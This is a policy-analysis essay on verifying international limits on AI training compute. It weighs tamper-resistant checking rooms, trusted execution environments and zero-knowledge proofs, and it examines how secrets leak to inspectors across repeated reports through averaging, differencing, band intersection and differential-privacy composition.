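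Speed is probably not the main obstacle. The paper calculates that part of one programmable chip, costing about $4,000, could hash 410 gigabits per second, and other researchers have built devices that clean packets at 100 gigabits per second. The hard drives needed to store a year of plain traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. But nobody has combined these parts in hardware or let hostile experts attack the result. The paper also leaves the checking room to later work. Its largest unsolved problem is that a model's outputs can vary slightly when a machine repeats the computation, so the operator could hide some data in them.

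The design is also less developed for training than for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* concentrates on users' requests and the model's answers. To monitor training, Cankaya would either draw the perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap the much higher-bandwidth internal links that carry gradients. With one large perimeter, a run could continue for weeks while sending very little past the taps.

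This matters for random sampling, which works here much as it does for the buildings at a chemical site. If 1% of the items are violations, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a forbidden training run could account for a large share of a site's computation and almost none of its outgoing traffic, so an inspector who sampled only traffic would probably miss it. Sampling chip-hours, as suggested for checking redacted logs, would work better. If 100,000 H100 chips run for a year, a run that just reached 10^25 FLOP would take about 0.8% of the chip-hours, and 300 random checks would give the inspector about a 91% chance of finding it. To sample chip-hours, the inspector would need a reliable account of what every chip was doing. Cankaya includes such accounting as a supporting mechanism but refers to other researchers' unpublished work for the details.

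The checks appear to need only a modest amount of computing. One step of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.9 × 10^19 operations. A rack of 72 chips, each achieving 400 teraFLOP/s, could repeat that step in about 23 minutes and do 300 checks in five days. Each check would take longer if the rack had to imitate another maker's chips, or if the operator had not saved the model's state just before the chosen step.

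### One shared data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar division of labour. Narrow-purpose devices in each data centre would collect the evidence, and a data centre whose hardware and code both sides had verified would run the checks without revealing the inputs.

Cankaya considers a room in every data centre better for the operator than one shared site, because even encrypted secrets then stay in the building. But every additional room is another place where secrets can leak. A shared site would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its weights and settings there.

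Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, a forecast that concerns equipment nobody has built. They assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it, so the estimate allows for very secretive operators.

### Protected areas on the chip

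A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, might do the same job without a separate room. The chip keeps a program's data encrypted or isolated there, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. When the program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces to the manufacturer. An outsider can check this signed report, called an attestation, to learn which program started without seeing its data.

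Companies already sell this technology. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use it to show that they can't read what users send to some of their AI services, and NVIDIA's H100 supports it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending it to an entire data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. So far there are only separate products without common standards. With such a system, an operator could prove claims about a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. This would only partly help many operators, because they also want to hide the architecture.

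In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) supports the approach but considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware its biggest problem. Outsiders can't see how a manufacturer designs and makes its chips. A few manufacturers also control the keys, and anyone who obtained a key could in principle sign a false report without having the chip. Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to keep out snooping software, but an inspected operator has the chips in its own building and can tamper with them. Open chip designs, some of them already in commercial products, may make auditing easier, but outsiders still can't see what happens in the factories.

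How serious this is depends on who is inspecting. An American regulator might reasonably accept NVIDIA's signature on a report from an American data centre. China would have little reason to accept it, which is why Cankaya rejects any design that relies on a single manufacturer.

Better hardware would not solve two further problems. First, an attestation covers one program, but the same machine may be running another. Gloria Z calculates that a site with 10,000 chips could hide 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days by diverting 1% of its capacity. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take about three years. Second, the inspector has to know what the attested program does, which normally means reading its source code. Gloria Z leaves open whether the architecture can stay private during that review.

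### What still leaks

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. As the Llama example showed, a "yes, above 10^25 FLOP" still puts a lower bound on the size of a dense model. Checks that need judgement give away slightly more. Cankaya describes a system, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which carries up to two bits.

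The hashes can reveal how much data left the site. If the tap makes one hash for every 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, sending out a copy of Llama's finished weights would produce a burst of about 5.4 million hashes. An inspector who recognised the burst could calculate its size as 810 gigabytes and estimate the number of parameters. The operator could prevent this by keeping checkpoints inside the perimeter or by sending dummy traffic. Cankaya allows the operator to publish a simplified manifest that labels stretches of traffic as, for example, file downloads. The labels would help the inspector choose useful samples but would also make such bursts much easier to recognise.

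The number of samples and the time each one takes can also give clues. A larger model takes longer to re-run, so the delay between a request and its verdict is a clue to the model's size. If the inspector has to request a stretch of hashes to cover one complete file, the number of hashes is a clue to the file's size. Cankaya proposes that the operator's equipment release results in batches or at random times, which hides the delay but not the number of hashes.

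How much a verdict reveals depends on the checking program's rules. A verdict on whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP reveals much less than one on whether a model has more than 64 experts. Cankaya wants the room to accept new programs and apply them to old records, so that a cheat can't know which tests to prepare for. That flexibility would also let an inspector ask about trade secrets. Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used power readings and other telemetry to classify a model's size and to tell training from inference. The operator's main protection is to approve each program before it runs. But an operator with an unpublished kind of layer might have to ask for changes to the program, and the inspector would learn from the request alone that the layer exists.

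### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three failures. If the operator can't produce the records, or they don't match the hash, it fails the check outright. If the records match but the machines can't reproduce the output, the operator may have lied about the computation, or there may have been a technical error. If the machines disagree with each other, one of them may be faulty or rigged, and no result leaves the room.

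In a large system, innocent failures would be routine. If one honest sample in 100,000 failed because of a memory error or a software bug, an inspector who checked 3,000 samples a day would have a false alarm about once a month. A rigged machine could also fail on purpose to pass information to the inspector, one bit per failure. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

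After a failure, the system can initially report only the hashes of the suspicious data. The inspector can use these to locate the problem, but someone may have to look at the records to find its cause. Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure with escalating levels of disclosure, ending in a finding of either error or malice, but treats the investigation itself as out of scope. This omission is serious for an operator worried about trade secrets, because the operator can't know what an honest malfunction might force it to reveal.

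### Secrets in the checking room

In online discussion of a similar plan, one critic objected that repeating the operator's computations on machines the inspector trusts could expose algorithmic secrets and users' data. The critic was much less worried about the weights. At one kilobit per second, a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years to leak, while a learning-rate schedule would take a few seconds.

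One of the plan's designers agreed that this could be a problem and proposed treating the lowest achievable leak rate as an open research question. The designer added that their default plan would make most of this information transparent anyway. That would do little to reassure an operator that wants to keep it secret.

Cankaya's draft is stricter, saying that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter. It proposes keeping the room small, perhaps three racks, and guarding it far more closely than the rest of the site. The operator sees a copy of everything that leaves and retransmits it through its own equipment, which removes signals hidden in the light or the timing. These precautions make a leak much harder, but they depend on perfect physical isolation of machines that the inspector's side may have built, so an operator would be justified in waiting for independent tests.

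Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the inspector's machines. They prove cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Without the proof, the same pass would take less than half a second at 40% utilisation. Random sampling makes even this slow method usable. By proving a random sample of requests, 100 chips could check a fleet of 200,000 well enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rule.

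But the standard versions of these proofs hide only the weights. The operator must still publish the architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads. A newer method hides the architecture of image networks and reveals only their approximate scale. These results are for inference, so they don't yet let an operator prove facts about a training run while hiding the training method.

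### Comparison with redaction

| | Redacted records | Verdict-only system |
|---|---|---|
| What must be trusted | The operator's redactions, backed by spot checks of the originals | Guards, seals and optical parts, plus each side's own machine; for protected chips, the manufacturer |
| Readiness | Usable now | No complete prototype |
| Cost | Mostly staff time | Cankaya's target is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
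| After a false alarm | The operator can uncover one more field at a time | No agreed procedure, and the disputed sample may contain weights, data and settings |

For a simple compute limit, redaction is currently better on all four counts, because the operator can show the inputs to the compute formula and redact its settings and code. A verdict-only system becomes more attractive when the rule concerns something the operator can't show, such as which model is running or how it was trained. Cankaya considers such rules and expects that checking total training compute alone would not be enough to enforce them.

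The two approaches could also be combined. A checking room that enforced only the 10^25 limit could take in redacted scheduler logs and power readings, add up the computation for each run and report whether any undeclared run exceeded the limit. It would never need the weights or the training data, and after a false alarm the operator would have to show the inspector only a log. It would be much more like a nuclear information barrier, and much easier for both sides to examine, than a room that has to re-run a frontier model. A false log could still produce a wrong verdict, so the inspector would need the same spot checks as for redacted records.

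## How leakage accumulates over repeated inspections

A rule on training compute would require years of inspections, so an inspector would collect many reports about the same site. Within a single visit, an inspector can combine the step time with the size of a checkpoint to estimate the batch size. Repeated visits also let the inspector compare reports, and rounding or noise that hides a secret in one report may not hide it across twenty.

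### The mosaic theory in American law

American lawyers were arguing about the mosaic effect decades before anyone proposed inspecting AI sites, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave an authoritative statement of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Under a project called MKULTRA, the CIA paid at least 80 universities and other institutions between 1953 and 1966 for research on controlling human behaviour. In 1977 a lawyer and a doctor used the Freedom of Information Act to request the names of the institutions and researchers involved. The agency released the names of 59 institutions that had consented, but withheld those of 21 others and all the individual researchers.

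The law protected the researchers as intelligence sources. The Court let the CIA withhold the institutions' names as well, because someone who knew the field could often identify the researcher from the institution. It quoted lower courts, going back to 1972, which had reasoned that a seemingly trivial item can matter greatly to someone who sees the wider picture. An AI operator could make the same argument about a list of servers, which is harmless alone but lets an inspector match power readings to jobs.

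This argument has no natural limit. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed only with the result in *Sims*, called the class of protected information "boundless" and thought it would cover even road maps and telephone books. David Pozen, then a Yale law student with an article on the theory due in the *Yale Law Journal*, said in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, that the government could apply the theory to "pretty much anything", and that opponents could hardly rebut a claim about unknown adversaries using information in unknown ways. In his worst example, the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings after the attacks of September 2001 without considering what each hearing might reveal. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the theory as a fact about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument.

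Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case that the government had lost after relying on the theory. A reporter had asked for totals on the FBI's use of search warrants that delay notice to the target. The judge assessed the alleged danger independently, found it unconvincing and ordered the government to release the totals.

An AI agreement could require the same kind of analysis. An operator that wanted to withhold its chip counts would have to name the other records and show what someone could calculate by combining them. This should be easier than in intelligence cases, because formulas for training runs exist and a reviewer can check the arithmetic. But the U.S. Supreme Court also observed that explaining why information must stay secret can itself reveal information. An operator that explained its worry to the inspector would show the inspector how to work out the secret, so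 the explanation should probably go to a neutral reviewer.

### Four ways to combine reports

The simplest method is averaging. Suppose an operator reports the file size of a finished model with a fresh random error of about 20% each time. For Llama 3.1 405B, one report would give the number of parameters to within about 81 billion. If the inspector averages $k$ reports, the errors partly cancel:

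$$\text{error of the average} = \frac{\text{error of one report}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

After sixteen reports, the error falls to 5%, or about 20 billion parameters. It falls this much only if the errors in the individual estimates are independent and aren't biased in one direction. If the inspector uses the same wrong guess about utilisation in every estimate, more reports won't remove the resulting error.

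Differencing, or subtracting one inspection's total from the next, can reveal the size of a single job even when small jobs are reported only as a combined total. Suppose the total for finished jobs is 1,104,000 chip-hours on Monday and 1,152,000 on Tuesday, and only one job finished in between. That job used 48,000 chip-hours. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, it could have trained a dense model with 8 to 24 billion parameters. If both totals were rounded to the nearest 10,000, an inspector could still tell that the job used between 40,000 and 60,000 chip-hours.

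Intersection works on bands. The Llama run used 30.84 million chip-hours. Suppose three agencies each ask for this figure within a factor of two but draw their bands differently:

- 16 to 32 million
- 20 to 40 million
- 28 to 56 million

Someone with all three reports knows that the figure is between 28 and 32 million. The highest plausible model size is then about 3.4 times the lowest, down from 4.5 times with a single band. Knowing the exact figure would only reduce this to 3.2 times.

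An inspector who can change the threshold can also use yes-or-no verdicts to narrow a value to a band. If the inspector knows that a model has between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, they could ask whether it has more than 550 billion, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers would give the size to within 1 billion parameters.

Linking combines inspection records with facts from other sources. Suppose an operator hides its chip counts by reporting each job as a share of the site's chips, and the largest job used two thirds of them. If a supplier announces that it delivered 24,576 chips to the site, the job used 16,384. A building permit could help check the supplier's figure. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a permit for 34 megawatts suggests about 24,000 chips. Release dates can identify the model behind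 a coded job name, especially if only one large job ended in the months before a launch. Prices are weaker clues, because a low price may mean either that the model has few active parameters or that the company is selling at a loss.

Much of this outside information is already available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes permits and company publications as insufficient on their own and satellite images as an independent check on them. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden sites using infrared images, news reports, social media and documents from suppliers of data-centre equipment. An inspectorate that followed this advice would routinely hold the information needed for linking.

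### How far the leak can go

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that answers to enough questions can expose almost an entire database, even when every answer is slightly wrong. For example, an operator might hold records of $n$ jobs, each with a secret yes or no, such as whether the job trained a mixture of experts. An inspector can pick any group of jobs and ask how many have a "yes", and the operator adds an error to each answer. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an inspector who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct nearly all the records.

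The inspector does this by searching for a set of records that fits all the answers. A set that is wrong about many jobs will give a count that is too far off for at least one of the random groups, which rules it out. Eventually only sets that are almost entirely correct remain. For 10,000 jobs, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so rounding each count to the nearest ten would add far too little error to prevent this. (The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows, so 100 isn't an exact threshold.)

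The original method needs more questions than there are records, so an inspector who gets thirty fixed totals a year would never have enough answers. A checking room like the one Cankaya proposes might supply them, since it would screen millions of workloads a day and accept new programs. An operator could therefore protect itself better by controlling which groups an inspector can ask about than by rounding the answers more coarsely.

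Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the chance of each output. It also provides a way to add up the loss from repeated releases, which Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) explain in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. The parameter ε limits the loss from one release, and δ is a small amount of probability by which an output may exceed that limit.

Under the basic rule, the losses simply add up, so 100 releases with an ε of 0.1 have a total ε of 10. An advanced rule gives a smaller total in exchange for a small δ:

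$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

With $k$ = 100 releases and δ = 10^-6, the first term is about 5.3 and the second about 1.1, for a total of about 6.3. The total grows more slowly than under the basic rule because the random errors in different releases partly cancel. With these values of ε and δ, the advanced rule gives a lower total only after about 35 releases.

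In a single release with an ε of 0.1, the presence of a particular record can make an output at most 11% more likely. At a total ε of 10, a set of outputs could be 22,000 times as likely with the record as without it, and at 6.3 more than 500 times, so neither total guarantees much privacy. Kairouz and colleagues worked out the exact limit for repeated releases, and a simplified version of their result lowers the total in this example to about 5.8. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists many later attempts to calculate the loss more closely. Better rules give a lower estimate of how much has leaked, but the loss still grows with every release.

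These rules hold even if the inspector chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, and whatever else the inspector knows, so they cover linking. But they add up the loss to a record only across the releases that use it. An operator that includes each finished job in only one monthly report exposes that job once. The inspector could still average many months of reports to find a habit that appears in every month's jobs, such as a preferred architecture.

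### What a sequence of visits reveals

Some secrets emerge only through repeated observation. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes an American case in which police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month. An appeals court held that the tracking gave a full picture of the driver's life, which a single trip would not. The Supreme Court upheld the result mainly because the police had physically attached the device, but some justices also considered the length of the monitoring important. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked how courts should decide when separate observations add up to a mosaic. Deciding how many visits are too many under an AI agreement would be just as difficult.

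DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which used roughly the same training compute, show how much a change can reveal. An inspector who visited during both runs and saw the size of the finished weights each time would have seen it fall from 560 to 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. With similar compute and a quarter of the parameters, the second model must have trained on roughly four times as many tokens. A rival who learned this before publication would have known that DeepMind had changed how it divided compute between parameters and data.

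Network records could show a change of architecture. If inspectors find only dense-model traffic on three quarterly visits and heavy all-to-all exchanges on the fourth, the operator has probably started to train mixtures of experts. Records from the fourth visit alone would show the current architecture, but not that the operator had recently changed it. Similarly, if generation rises from 5% to 30% of the chip-hours in training jobs over a year, the operator may have added a large reinforcement-learning stage.

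Failures can be just as informative. A large job that stops after three weeks and never resumes, followed by one with a different step time, suggests that an approach didn't work. If other records showed what the approach was, a rival could avoid spending three weeks on it.

An inspector can't ignore trends, because cheating may only show up in comparisons over time. If declared chip-hours fall by half while the site's power use stays the same, something undeclared may be running. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear facilities submit itemised lists of their material, including changes since the last report. The IAEA uses these lists to calculate whether any material is missing.

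### Remedies and what they cost the inspector

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative disclosure budget | Any combination of the releases it counts | Leaks that nobody knows how to count |
| Fixed noise | Averaging | Differencing |
| Consistent bands | Intersection | Watching when a value crosses a boundary |
| Rotating inspectors | Building up knowledge in one person's head | Combining reports in shared files |
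| Limits on retention | Comparing reports from different years | Comparing recent reports, and memory |
| Separate teams | Combining different kinds of record | Averaging and differencing within one kind |

A disclosure budget limits the total leak and counts each release toward that limit. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) describes this accounting for differential privacy and gives a formula for dividing the total among many releases. For 1,000 releases with a total ε of 1 and a δ of 10^-6, each release could have an ε of about 0.003, three times what the basic rule allows. With the usual method of adding noise, each count of jobs would then be wrong by about 330 on average. An error of that size would be tolerable in a count of 18,600 evaluations, but it would make the count useless for finding one forbidden run.

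An operator could also exploit the budget by provoking false alarms until the inspectors had used it up, then starting a forbidden run. To prevent this, an agreement would need to reserve some of the budget for investigations or exempt the basic compliance verdict from it.

Budgets are harder to define for power readings or walk-throughs, because no formula calculates how much information they leak. Nobody appears to have measured leakage over repeated inspections of an AI site, so any limit would be a guess. As a first test, the laboratory behind AcmeTrace could release its original six-month log to analysts one month at a time, with the sensitive fields removed. After each release, it could compare the analysts' estimates of its models with the truth.

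A budget for verdicts can undercount leakage. Cankaya counts one bit for each check that a rigged machine deliberately fails, but if the inspector can see which check failed, the machine can also send information through its choice of check. At 3,000 checks a day, a machine that fails one check a month can choose from about 90,000, which conveys about 16 bits. Over a year that comes to roughly 25 bytes, enough for a peak learning rate and several other settings but not a detailed schedule. Reporting only the monthly number of failures would close most of this channel, but the inspector would no longer know which records to investigate.

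With fixed noise, the operator draws a random error once and uses it in every report of the same quantity. Averaging the reports therefore doesn't reduce the error, and the inspector's estimate never improves. If the error can be as large as 20%, a run reported at between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of a 10^25 limit. Both sides would have to help choose the error, or the operator would pick one that kept the reported compute below the limit.

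Fixed noise also gives little protection against differencing. If the operator overstates both totals in the earlier example by 20%, the job between them appears to have used 57,600 chip-hours instead of 48,000. Fresh noise of 20% on each total would hide the job completely, but the inspector could average out the noise if the operator reported the same totals repeatedly. An operator could avoid both problems by giving each job its own fixed error and calculating the totals from the altered figures.

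If every agency uses the same band boundaries, inspectors can't narrow a figure by combining overlapping bands, but they also can't ask for a narrower band when a figure looks suspicious. Daily reports on a running job would still leak information. A job on 16,384 chips adds about 393,000 chip-hours a day, so on the day it enters the band from 20 to 40 million, the inspector knows its total to within 2%. If 25 days earlier it entered the previous band, which starts at 10 million, the inspector can also calculate that it uses roughly 16,000 chips. An operator could prevent this by reporting each job only when it ends, but then the inspector couldn't stop a forbidden run in progress.

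The other three remedies limit what people can remember or combine. Rotating inspectors would stop any one person from watching an operator's methods develop. But newcomers are less likely to notice that something has changed, and rotation increases the number of people who know some of the operator's secrets. According to Krawec, the IAEA does the opposite of frequent rotation with its open-source analysts, giving each a set of countries to follow. Cankaya suggests that operators could instead require inspection teams with diverse backgrounds, whose members watch each other. This makes smuggling harder, but honest inspectors would still remember what they saw.

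Limits on retention would require inspectors to delete old reports, much as chemical inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. Inspectors then couldn't re-examine the reports when they learned of a new way to cheat, and nobody could prove that they had kept no copies. Cankaya's design, in which the inspector keeps only hashes, avoids part of this problem.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a related system in which states prove that changes to their arsenals obey a treaty. The recipient can discard each proof after checking it. For 10,000 updates a day over 30 years, the remaining data would take up about 22.3 gigabytes, or roughly 200 bytes per update. Long-term checking would therefore not require a growing archive of readable secrets, and storage would not be an obstacle. However, proving a declared change to an arsenal is much simpler than proving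 the contents of a training run.

Separate teams could each receive only one kind of record, such as scheduler logs or power readings. No team could then use the step time and chip count to estimate the batch size. But the inspectorate would lose the ability to compare different kinds of records, which is one of its best defences against false ones. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing three streams of information: what states declare, what inspectors collect, and what the agency learns from open sources and other states. The agency's open-source database collects new material twice a day, and analysts use it in annual reviews of each country.

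A checking room could compare the logs with the power readings and tell both teams only whether the records match. If they didn't match, someone would still have to look at both sets to find out why.
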